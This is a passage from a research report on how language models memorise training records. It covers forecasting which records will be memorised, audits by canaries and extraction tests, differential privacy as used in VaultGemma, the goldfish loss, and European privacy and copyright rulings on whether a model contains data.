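| Riskiest share of WildChat deleted | Recall on the separate sample | Expected rate | Observed rate |
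|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0% | 4.48% | 4.32% |
| 5% | 24.8% | 3.85% | 3.55% |
| 10% | 37.1% | 3.40% | 2.90% |

The observed rate was lower than expected each time, so there is no sign in this test that other sequences were memorised in place of the deleted ones. Deletion seems instead to have protected some of the remaining sequences. This may be because chatbot conversations contain a lot of repeated text, so a deleted sequence may have been one of several near-copies.

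The random deletions fit this explanation. If sequences had no effect on one another, deleting a random tenth of WildChat should have left the rate at 4.87%, but it fell to 4.54%. A similar proportional fall would account for about half of the gap between the expected 3.40% and the observed 2.90%.

The test could still miss an onion effect. If the classifier caught more than 37.1% of the memorised sequences in the data it was ranking, the true expected rate would be lower than 3.40%. At 50% recall it would be 2.71%, and the observed 2.90% would suggest that newly memorised sequences had replaced some of those removed. Deleting near-copies also protects some of the remaining sequences, which could hide a smaller number of newly exposed ones. The newly exposed sequences matter for privacy even when the total falls, because they may belong to different people.

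A direct test would compare lists of memorised sequences instead of rates. Researchers would count the remaining sequences that the model memorised after deletion but not before, then count those memorised in one run on the full data but not in another with a different seed. A higher count after deletion would be evidence of an onion effect. Borkar and colleagues have already trained models on The Stack with three seeds, both with and without deletion, but they report only the rates.

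### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

A developer who deletes a flagged example will never learn whether the model would have memorised it. If the finished model leaks nothing, the deletion may have prevented a leak, or there may never have been a risk. To check the forecast, the developer has to train a model with some flagged text left in the data, which can be harmless public text.

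Economists have long faced the same difficulty, since publishing a price forecast can change prices. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that stay calibrated despite their influence, meaning that events given a 10% chance still happen about 10% of the time. But such predictions can be useless for distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. A developer who deleted the riskiest tenth of WildChat and then gave every remaining sequence a 2.9% chance of memorisation would be well calibrated, but those predictions wouldn't help the developer choose which sequences to check next.

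Perdomo assumes that each prediction affects only the outcome it describes, but deleting one person's email address may change whether a model leaks someone else's. The six measurements in the fine-tuning forecast each depend only on the base model and the sequence itself, so a sequence keeps the same risk score however much other data the developer deletes.

Copy counts and phrase overlaps change as data is deleted, and a developer can recalculate them after each round. But to find out whether new sequences have become extractable, the developer has to fine-tune on the reduced data and test the resulting model. The forecast is still useful for choosing what to delete first. Deleting 1% of FineWeb in one round left no memorised sequences, while deleting 10% of The Stack and WildChat still left tens of thousands.

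## What can an audit of training data establish?

An audit can prove that a model reproduces a particular record, but it can rarely prove that the model will not. Auditors can search the dataset before training, plant artificial records in it and see what the model learns of them, or test the trained model on real records. The table shows what each method can establish about one record, such as a patient's letter.

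| Audit | What it can establish about the letter | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the data | Whether the letter is in the dataset, and how many copies there are | Whether the model will memorise it |
| Planting canaries | How readily the model memorises artificial records similar to the letter | Whether the model treats the letter in the same way |
| Testing the finished model | That the model reproduces the letter, if an attempt succeeds | Whether another prompt would work, if every attempt fails |

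### Searching the data

Searching the dataset is the only direct way to establish whether it contains a record. The search also gives the number of copies, which forecasters can use to rank records by their risk of being memorised.

Even if an audit finds that a record is absent from the training data, the information in it may appear there in other documents. For example, a patient's name and diagnosis may be in the data even if their letter is not. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared documents held out of the Pile's training set with the text in that set. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word phrases in a held-out Wikipedia article also occurred in the training text. The average was 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for computer code.

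A search also depends on the accuracy of the developer's records of what went into training. For example, Kuditipudi and colleagues report that the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model labelled "deduplicated" is mislabelled. Duan and colleagues had earlier tested whether attacks could recognise sequences from the latest 100 training steps at successive checkpoints, and this was the only model on which the attacks stayed close to chance throughout. The wrong label would explain this result, because the sequences they took to be recent came from a different dataset's training order.

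### Canaries and how the secret appears

A canary is an artificial record, usually containing a random secret, that an auditor adds to the training data. The auditor knows how many copies were added and where, and can check after training whether the model reveals the secret. A good test also needs similar records that the model never trained on, so that lucky guesses don't count as memorisation. Noor and colleagues held out 1,000 such records.

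The number of copies does not determine the result by itself. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 20-billion-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Each of 64 canaries added an invented customer name and a four-digit code to an ordinary question, and the correct answer included both. Canaries replaced ordinary examples, so every run had 10,003 examples. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model receives the question as input, but the loss covers only the answer.

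To detect partial learning, the researchers ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them, and calculated a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A model that has learned nothing about the true code ranks it about 5,000th on average, which is an exposure of about 1. Rank 1 gives the maximum exposure of 13.29. Each extra point of exposure means the true code's rank has halved.

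In training, the question contained the code in one version and the word "[redacted]" in the other. The researchers hid the code when testing both. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the code was redacted in training, but was still below 1.2 after 64 when it was visible. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the question instead of linking it to the customer. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model always gave that code.

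If an auditor tested the second model with the original questions, it would produce every code, and the auditor might wrongly report severe memorisation. If the auditor hid the codes, the model would produce almost none of them, but that result would not apply to secrets that appear only in the answer, such as a diagnosis not mentioned in the patient's question. Codes disguised in the question, for example as binary digits, generally gave results in between. Secrets therefore have to appear in the canaries in the same way as they do in the real records.

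### Timing and company

Schwarzschild and colleagues then kept the number of appearances fixed and changed other things. All these canaries had their codes redacted in the question.

| Model | Appearances per canary | Comparison | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, rewriting emails | 8 | First fifth of training, then last fifth | 3.26, then 6.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constant learning rate | 8 | First fifth of training, then last fifth | 3.68, then 13.29 |
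| GPT-OSS-20B, falling learning rate | 8 | First fifth of training, then last fifth | 8.76, then 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constant learning rate | 4 | All canaries appear 4 times, then a mixture of frequencies | 3.36, then 13.29 |

For the email model, moving the canaries from the start of training to the end improved the true code's median rank from about 1,040 to about 90. With a falling learning rate, the same move worsened the median rank from about 23 to about 4,000, probably because the tiny last steps of such a run teach the model little. Many developers use a falling learning rate, and an auditor who places canaries late in such a run could miss most of the memorisation.

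The last row matters most for interpreting an audit. The same canaries, still appearing four times each, went from weakly detectable to fully learned because of the other canaries in the data. Canaries with many copies may teach the model to attach codes to names in general, which would make each individual code easier to learn. The experiments do not isolate the cause, and the mixed runs also contained a different total number of canary examples.

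To save computation, many auditors plant all their canaries in a single training run instead of training many models, but the canaries can interfere with each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) starts from the finding that this interference weakens such audits, and proposes a way to choose canaries that interfere with each other less. The resulting audits detect more, but they are still weaker than audits based on many runs.

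### When canaries limit the risk to real records

A canary test that detects no memorisation is evidence about real records only if those records are no easier to memorise than the canaries. An auditor can try to ensure this by choosing canaries that are typical of the real data or unusually easy to memorise.

Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 records at random from the kind the developer wants to protect, plants them, and cannot extract any. If 0.1% of such records leaked, the chance of finding none would be

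(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the auditor can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 0.1%, provided that records leak independently of each other. That is a useful limit on the total. In a dataset of a million similar records, however, up to 1,000 could still leak, and the test gives no clue which. It also covers only records with the same number of copies. It would not apply to a letter that someone had forwarded a dozen times.

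The alternative is to plant records that the model memorises more easily than any real one. In the Google study *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) asked a chatbot to write plausible company emails at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent. The resulting emails were distinctive but still close enough to real ones for a model to learn. They planted 3,000 in a training set of 465,611 Enron emails, held back another 3,000 for comparison, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B.

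These canaries were easier to detect than older types, which included random tokens, fixed templates filled with invented personal details, and real emails held out from training. The best temperature depended on the test and on how many weights the developer trained. Membership tests worked best on the strangest emails, while attempts to make the model complete the text worked best on moderately unusual ones. Under the most restricted form of fine-tuning, a smaller model was most likely to memorise ordinary-sounding canaries, and training more weights shifted the effect towards stranger ones.

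No single canary is therefore the worst case for every model. Mitchell and colleagues also trained a model with a small amount of random noise, a technique meant to protect individual records. Only the new canaries revealed a worrying level of leakage, equivalent to an attacker who catches 75% of the planted records while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. An auditor using any older type would have judged the model safe, and a future canary might likewise reveal leakage that the new ones miss.

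They conclude that low measured leakage is necessary for calling a model private but often not sufficient. Planting canaries also has drawbacks. Ten copies of each of the 3,000 canaries replaced 6.4% of the training data, and many copies of the strangest emails made the model worse at predicting real emails.

### How many attempts would it take?

An auditor can also test real records on the finished model. The usual test checks a single greedy continuation, but chatbots usually sample their words at random and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count attempts. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if someone who gives the model the start of the passage n times will get the exact continuation at least once with probability p or more. If each attempt succeeds with probability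 q, then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, so n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

An auditor who has the passage can calculate q without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each correct token. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched it.

One of their examples is a 50-token continuation that the 12-billion-weight Pythia model fails to reproduce under greedy decoding. The model's first choice is correct for 36 tokens. It then ranks the correct token second, so greedy decoding takes a wrong turn and does not recover. After that point, given the correct text so far, the model's first choice is right every time. When software samples from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the whole continuation comes out with probability 0.162. For a 90% chance of success, an attacker needs

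n ≥ log(0.1) / log(0.838) ≈ 13.03

which means 14 attempts. Four attempts are enough for an even chance. The greedy test would have recorded this passage as not memorised.

The number of attempts needed rises very steeply with the model's loss. If software samples directly from the model's probabilities, each attempt generates a given 50-token continuation with probability q = e^(−50L), where L is the average loss per token.

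| Average loss per token | Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 341 |
| 0.2 | 0.0045% | about 51,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 72 billion | about 170 billion |

A passage with a loss of 0.2 takes about 150 times as many attempts to extract as one with a loss of 0.1, so a forecast that groups both as "low loss" hides most of the difference in risk.

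Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 Enron emails in the Pile. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, while 9.04% could be extracted by sampling with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The rate for sampling has a ceiling because choosing only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step can never produce a passage that contains a token outside that set.

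The greedy test instead exaggerates the risk when an attacker makes few attempts. The share of emails that an attacker had a 50% chance of extracting from the 2.8-billion-weight model reached 1.3% only at about 17 attempts. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, but GPT-Neo 1.3B leaked more at every number of attempts.

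With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage it never trained on. To check this, researchers ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. The model had a 90% chance of producing a given email within 500,000 attempts for 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The unseen emails came from a collection built for spam filtering, so they may have been harder to guess than ordinary company emails. The gap is still large enough to suggest that most extractions reflect memorisation.

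How often extraction attempts must succeed to be dangerous depends on the secret. An attacker can often check whether a card number works, so one success in thousands of attempts may be enough. Developers can limit how often anyone queries a model on their own servers, but not a model whose weights they have released.

### Members that nobody can extract

In their membership study, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between detecting a record and extracting it. They used 128 reference models to attack a model with 140 million weights, trained for one pass over about 7 million web documents. Half of the documents in their pool had been used in training. Of the 1,000 that the attack marked most strongly as members, 713 were in the training data.

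They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and calculated the probability of the next 50. Even the easiest member to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt. By the formula above, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was small, and the two kinds of risk may overlap more in larger ones.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation, based on fine-tuned models. The evidence that a passage was in the training data is strongest at tokens where the model's first choice is wrong. Suppose that training raises the probability of a correct surname from 0.01 to 0.05. The loss on that token falls by 1.6, which is clear evidence of training, but sampling will still miss the surname 19 times out of 20. If a passage contains a few such tokens, it is easy to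 identify as training data, but the model will almost never reproduce it.

Membership attacks on pretrained models are often weak. In 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights with five attacks that don't require training reference models. The AUC was below 0.6 on every type of text except computer code from GitHub. It was unclear whether the attacks were poor or the models held little trace of individual documents. The attack that Hayes and colleagues used, which needs much more computation, did better, but its AUC stayed between about 0.55 and 0.70 for models of six sizes trained in the usual way. In one model, repeated passes over the data raised the AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

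Fine-tuned models are easier targets, partly because an attacker can fine-tune as many practice models as needed and know exactly which examples each one trained on. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) used such examples to train a detector on transformers, the standard design for language models. The detector also worked on models with quite different designs without further training.

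### Estimating each record's exposure without retraining

The need for reference models makes the strongest membership attacks too expensive for most audits. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate which examples such an attack would expose from a single trained model. They begin with linear regression, where they can work out how much higher the loss on an example would be if the model had not trained on it. To a first approximation,

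expected gap = 2 × ε² × h / (n − p)

ε is the error that would remain on the example even if the model used the true relationship, h measures how unusual the example's inputs are, n is the number of training examples and p is the number of input variables. An example with three times the typical error and twice the typical h has 18 times the typical gap. The most exposed records are therefore both unusual and hard to predict, and each record becomes less exposed as the dataset grows.

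For neural networks, the method applies a similar calculation to the last layer only. The evaluation measured how many of the 1% most vulnerable examples, according to an attack with 200 reference models, were in the top 5% of the method's ranking. A random ranking would put about 5% of them there.

| Task | Ranking by loss | Ranking by the new score |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images | 74.3% | 90.4% |
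| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 74.9% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences, whole model trained | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences, last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.2% |

Computing the new score is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 reference models. It clearly outperformed the loss on images and house prices, but on text it was barely better or worse. Dorseuil and colleagues did not test models that generate text. Even a perfect version of the score would rank records by how easily an attacker could detect them, which is a poor guide to which ones a model would reproduce.

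Because of the onion effect, they advise against using the ranking to delete records and suggest using it to choose canaries instead. An auditor could find the real records most at risk and plant artificial ones that resemble them, which would make a clean result more meaningful.

### Proving that a model trained on a record

A newspaper that suspects a developer of using its articles needs evidence that would convince a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks can't provide it. The newspaper would have to show that the model would be very unlikely to behave as it does if it had not trained on the article. Measuring that probability directly would mean training the same model again without the article, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money.

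Researchers have tried to get round this by comparing the article with others published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles cover different events, so the older one may be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to training on it. Another idea is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object to this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter.

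They accept three kinds of evidence, each of which avoids the need to retrain:

- **Random canaries.** The newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of each web page. If the model did not train on the page, the true number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all the possible numbers. The chance that it lands in the top k of N is at most k/N, so a place in the top 1,000 out of a billion would happen by accident at most once in a million times.
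- **Watermarks.** The publisher uses a secret key to favour certain words slightly throughout its text. A model trained on the text picks up the same preference, which a statistical test can detect even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.
- **Extraction.** The model produces a long and unpredictable passage word for word.

The first two require the publisher to act before the developer collects the data, so for most existing text only extraction remains. Its strength depends on how many other continuations were plausible:

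chance of a false accusation ≈ (prompts tried) / (plausible continuations)

This formula assumes that the plausible continuations are about equally likely. If each token in a 50-token passage had two equally plausible choices, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about 10¹⁵. The chance of producing the right one by luck in 1,000 prompts would be about one in a trillion. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" doesn't show that a model memorised the sequence, because the continuation is easy to predict.

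Extracting a text from a model does not show which copy the model learned from, since near-copies were often enough for extraction in the retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues. A newspaper that extracts its article has strong evidence that the model trained on the wording, but the model may have learned it from another website that quoted the article.

A failed extraction supports much weaker conclusions about a given record than a successful one. The auditor may have used the wrong prompt, and the next training run may memorise different records. After 1,000 failed attempts with the same prompt and model, the auditor can conclude only that the chance of extraction is below about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. If the chance were 0.3%, an attacker who made a million attempts would expect about 3,000 copies of the record. An auditor who has the record should therefore calculate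 directly the probability that the model outputs it, for every prompt that an attacker might plausibly use.

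## What can a privacy guarantee promise when nobody knows which examples are at risk?

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model, so a developer does not need to know which records the model would otherwise have memorised. The limit weakens quickly when a record has several copies, and training this way greatly reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. Alternatives that lose less accuracy and need less computation often prevent more copying of repeated text, but they guarantee little or nothing about a particular record.

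### A limit that covers every record

Let M be a training procedure that involves some chance, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one record. Let S be any set of possible outcomes, such as all the trained models that would recite a particular patient's letter. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

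A small ε means that training produces nearly the same distribution of models with or without the record. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the ε bound fails.

The limit needs no forecast because it holds for every pair of datasets. It covers a strange letter and a standard cookie notice equally. If p(x) is again the chance that a training run memorises record x, and p₀(x) is the chance that a model trained without x would produce it anyway, then

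p(x) ≤ e^ε × p₀(x) + δ

The guarantee holds without anyone having to estimate p(x). Its proof relies on randomness that the developer deliberately adds to training. Randomness in training also limits how well anyone can forecast memorisation.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the limit also holds whatever people later do with the model, unless they use the private data again. An extraction test, by contrast, covers only the prompts that the auditor tried. The same limit applies to membership inference attacks. At ε = 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members has at most about a 7.4% chance of detecting a member.

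### How training enforces the limit

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. Choose a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient for each record separately. Ordinary training needs only the total.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
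5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights, and the noise hides the remaining movement. The passage of font documentation in the fine-tuning experiments had a gradient of length about 71. With C set to 1, step 3 would divide that gradient by about 71 but leave a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. Clipping therefore most reduces the influence of the records that would otherwise move the weights furthest. Software then adds up the privacy loss over all the training steps to give the final ε.

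Step 4 adds the same amount of noise whatever the batch size, so developers use very large batches to make the noise small compared with what the records have in common.

### What ε = 2 allows

Suppose a patient's letter contains a reference number, and a model trained without the letter would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. At ε = 2, training on the letter can raise that chance to at most e² (about 7.4) in a million, plus δ.

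That calculation assumes the letter appears once. If it appears twice, getting to a dataset without it takes two removals, and each one multiplies the limit by e². For k copies, the factor is e^(kε).

| Copies | Factor at ε = 2 | Limit for a one-in-a-million secret | Limit for a one-in-a-billion secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million | 7.4 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million | 55 in a billion |
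| 3 | 403 | 0.04% | 0.4 in a million |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 22 in a million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | none | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million | none | 49% |

The allowance δ also grows with the number of copies, but at the value Google used for the model described below, it adds less than one percentage point to any figure here. This formula is general, and a calculation tailored to DP-SGD can lower the limit for small groups.

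Separate releases have a similar effect. If a developer trains three versions on the same letter, each at ε = 2, the combined limit for someone with access to all three is ε = 6, the same factor of 403 as for three copies.

The limit is also loose for text that a model could guess. If a private model guessed 0.04% of unseen passages, as OLMo 2 32B did, ε = 2 would let it reproduce up to 0.3% of its training passages. Those would have to be passages that a model could sometimes produce without training on them, so they would contain few secrets.

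### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test of the method at scale, a model with 1 billion weights that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens used for the larger Gemma 2 27B. The paper reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a separate record, even when sequences are repeated. A long medical file can run over several sequences, and the limit for the whole file is then weaker, as it is for text that appears in several copies. The training mixture included some documents up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. According to the table above, seven copies are enough to remove any limit on a one-in-a-million secret.

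Whether δ is small enough also depends on the size of the dataset. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. A procedure that published each sequence with probability δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would satisfy the definition and expose 1.4 sequences on average. DP-SGD doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the definition alone does not rule out such a failure.

Sinha and colleagues then tested for memorisation. They took about a million samples of training text, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near-matches, with an edit distance of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some text, but they detected none in VaultGemma. If the samples had been chosen at random, this would put the rate below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The whole dataset could then still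 contain up to 38,000 memorised sequences.

The result is better than the guarantee requires, since the samples came from data with some repeated documents. The noise probably suppresses copying of repeated text much more than anyone can prove.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining data, so it did not stop the model from memorising repeated records when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy protection. Sinha and colleagues warn that even if a developer fine-tunes privately, an ordinary base model may already have memorised personal data.

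The loss of ability is large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, released in 2019. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues, and the last two from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured what share of the factual claims in each model's writing were correct.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
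|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy, writing about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Factual accuracy, writing about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. But the drop was sharpest on general knowledge, where Feldman's theory would predict a drop. If each record barely changes a model, the model will struggle to learn facts that only a few records contain.

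Private training also uses far more computation. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, or 53 trillion tokens. Using the formula 6 × weights × tokens, that is about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 15 times as many as for the 12-billion-weight Pythia model.

Sinha and colleagues called VaultGemma the largest open model trained privately from the start, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first with 1 billion weights. No larger one seems to have appeared since, and the factual-accuracy study from September 2026 still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. The best public models are far larger, and nobody has shown how large the drawbacks of private training would be at their size.

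### Measures that come without a guarantee

Most developers rely on less demanding measures, starting with deduplication. Deduplication greatly reduces memorisation on average, but it doesn't guarantee protection for any particular record, because the search can miss near-copies and the model still trains normally on the copy that remains. It also makes differential privacy more useful, since a record that appears only once gets the full protection of ε.

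*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in every k out of the training loss. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest diverge from the original.

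Whether a token is skipped depends on the 13 tokens before it, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model could learn the whole passage from several copies with different parts missing.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with k = 3. Suppose a model gives probability 0.999 to each memorised token and 0.95 to each skipped one. The chance of reproducing n tokens exactly is then

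0.999^(2n/3) × 0.95^(n/3)

This is 1.06% for 256 tokens, compared with 77.4% under ordinary training, and 75% for 16 tokens, compared with 98%. The method therefore protects long passages much better than short secrets. With k = 4, a five-token secret has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of containing no skipped token.

In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. Ordinary training led it to memorise 84 of the articles word for word, and the goldfish loss with k = 4 led it to memorise none. Two later studies found similar results in other sizes of model:

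- *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion weights and scored how much of a 500-token continuation they reproduced in order, where 1 is a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-weight model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.
- *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued the training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Exact copying fell to about the level for text the models had not been trained on, with a small rise in the larger model. The probable reason is that this model had already memorised the skipped tokens during its original pretraining.

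The model lost little ability, but at k = 4 it needs about 26.7 billion tokens of text to get 20 billion tokens' worth of training. Hans and colleagues also state that the method "comes with no guarantees". Copies with different wording can have different gaps, and an attacker who searches over many possible continuations recovers more text when k is large. Membership inference also still works. One attack had caught over 95% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. At k = 3 or 4 it caught fewer than 10%, but a stronger attack still caught more than 60%.

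Output filters check what the model writes without changing the model. A typical filter stores a compact index of phrases from the training data and blocks any output that matches one. A properly built index never misses a phrase it contains, but the only guarantee this gives for an individual record is that the service will not print its indexed phrases verbatim. Hans and colleagues note that such filters can miss near-copies. Anyone who has the model's weights can also run it without the filter.

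| Measure | Promise about one record | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The record multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most a known factor, plus δ | Records with several copies |
| Deduplication | None | Near-copies, and the copy that remains |
| Goldfish loss | None | Short secrets, and copies with different wording |
| Output filter | The service will not print the exact string | Reworded copies, and access to the weights |

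Differential privacy gives its strongest guarantee for a letter that appears once, and no meaningful guarantee for song lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites. The goldfish loss works well on the lyrics but gives the letter's author no assurance.

### A legal test about likelihood

European privacy law does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion concludes that regulators cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must decide case by case.

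It must be insignificantly likely, "for any data subject", that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model or that queries could draw it out, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time they would take, so they can judge a public model more strictly than one that only a company's own staff can access.

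The test concerns any person, so a low average rate alone cannot satisfy it. The EDPB adds that when a model withstands known attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. It also notes that measures applied to outputs may do nothing to stop someone extracting data directly from the weights.

Differential privacy fits this test best, and the EDPB names it as an example of the techniques regulators should look for. But VaultGemma's guarantee would not settle whether the model passes, because the law protects people and the guarantee applies to each sequence separately. One person's details may appear on twenty web pages. The EDPB also gives no number for "insignificant", so it is unclear whether a factor of 7.4 is small enough.

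### A legal test about presence

Copyright cases in Munich have depended on whether a model contains a work. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German music collecting society. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the disputed song lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and held that this was itself a reproduction. The court considered it irrelevant that the model stores probability values instead of plain text. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the order covers nine lyrics, both in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter could block the lyrics in the outputs but would not remove them from the model.

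OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before the higher court in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported a second victory for GEMA, against the maker of a music generator. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to the law publisher Conventus Law, the court disagreed because repeating an identical prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged and so does not steer the model. Having ruled out chance and steering, the court accepted one output per work as proof. The law firm CMS says that judgment is not final either.

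The court's reasoning about repeated prompts is correct but incomplete. If a single output is enough to show that a work is present, a work the model outputs once in 100,000 attempts would count the same as one it outputs every time.

Critics dispute the principle itself. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, argues that the OpenAI ruling treats statistical traces as fixed copies and stretches the meaning of reproduction. The English ruling on Stable Diffusion also weighs against the principle.

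The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended in November 2026 that it decline to answer the two questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives part of the reason, which is that no evidence showed Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still discusses whether training and the trained model involve reproduction in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), and calls some of these views provisional. The court does not have to follow his advice.

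Differential privacy does little to help a developer pass the Munich test, because popular lyrics have too many copies in the training data for its limit to be meaningful. Removing the lyrics, searching for near-copies or using the goldfish loss would help more.

### Is a low average rate enough?

One argument for promising an average rate is that developers can measure it on a sample, predict it fairly well and compare it between models. A promise about every record currently limits a model to roughly the abilities of one from 2019. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that, at the hearing in the Google case, the company's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text. A rule that demanded zero risk for every record would exclude nearly every useful model.

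An average accurately describes each person's risk if everyone's risk is the same. Suppose a model will memorise 1,000 of a million records, selected purely at random. Each person then faces a risk of 0.1%, and no forecast could identify some records as more likely to be memorised than others.

The evidence on copy counts shows that risk is far from equal. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the records each have a 90% chance of being memorised, and the other 999,000 each have a 0.01% chance. The model still memorises about 1,000 records, and the average risk is still 0.1%. But the people behind the first group face 900 times the average risk, and a developer who counted copies might have been able to identify them. The average becomes less useful for judging any one person's risk as forecasts get better at distinguishing high-risk records from the rest.

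A developer can also lower the average memorisation rate without protecting anyone. Doubling the dataset by adding text that the model never memorises can halve the rate while leaving nearly as many people exposed as before.

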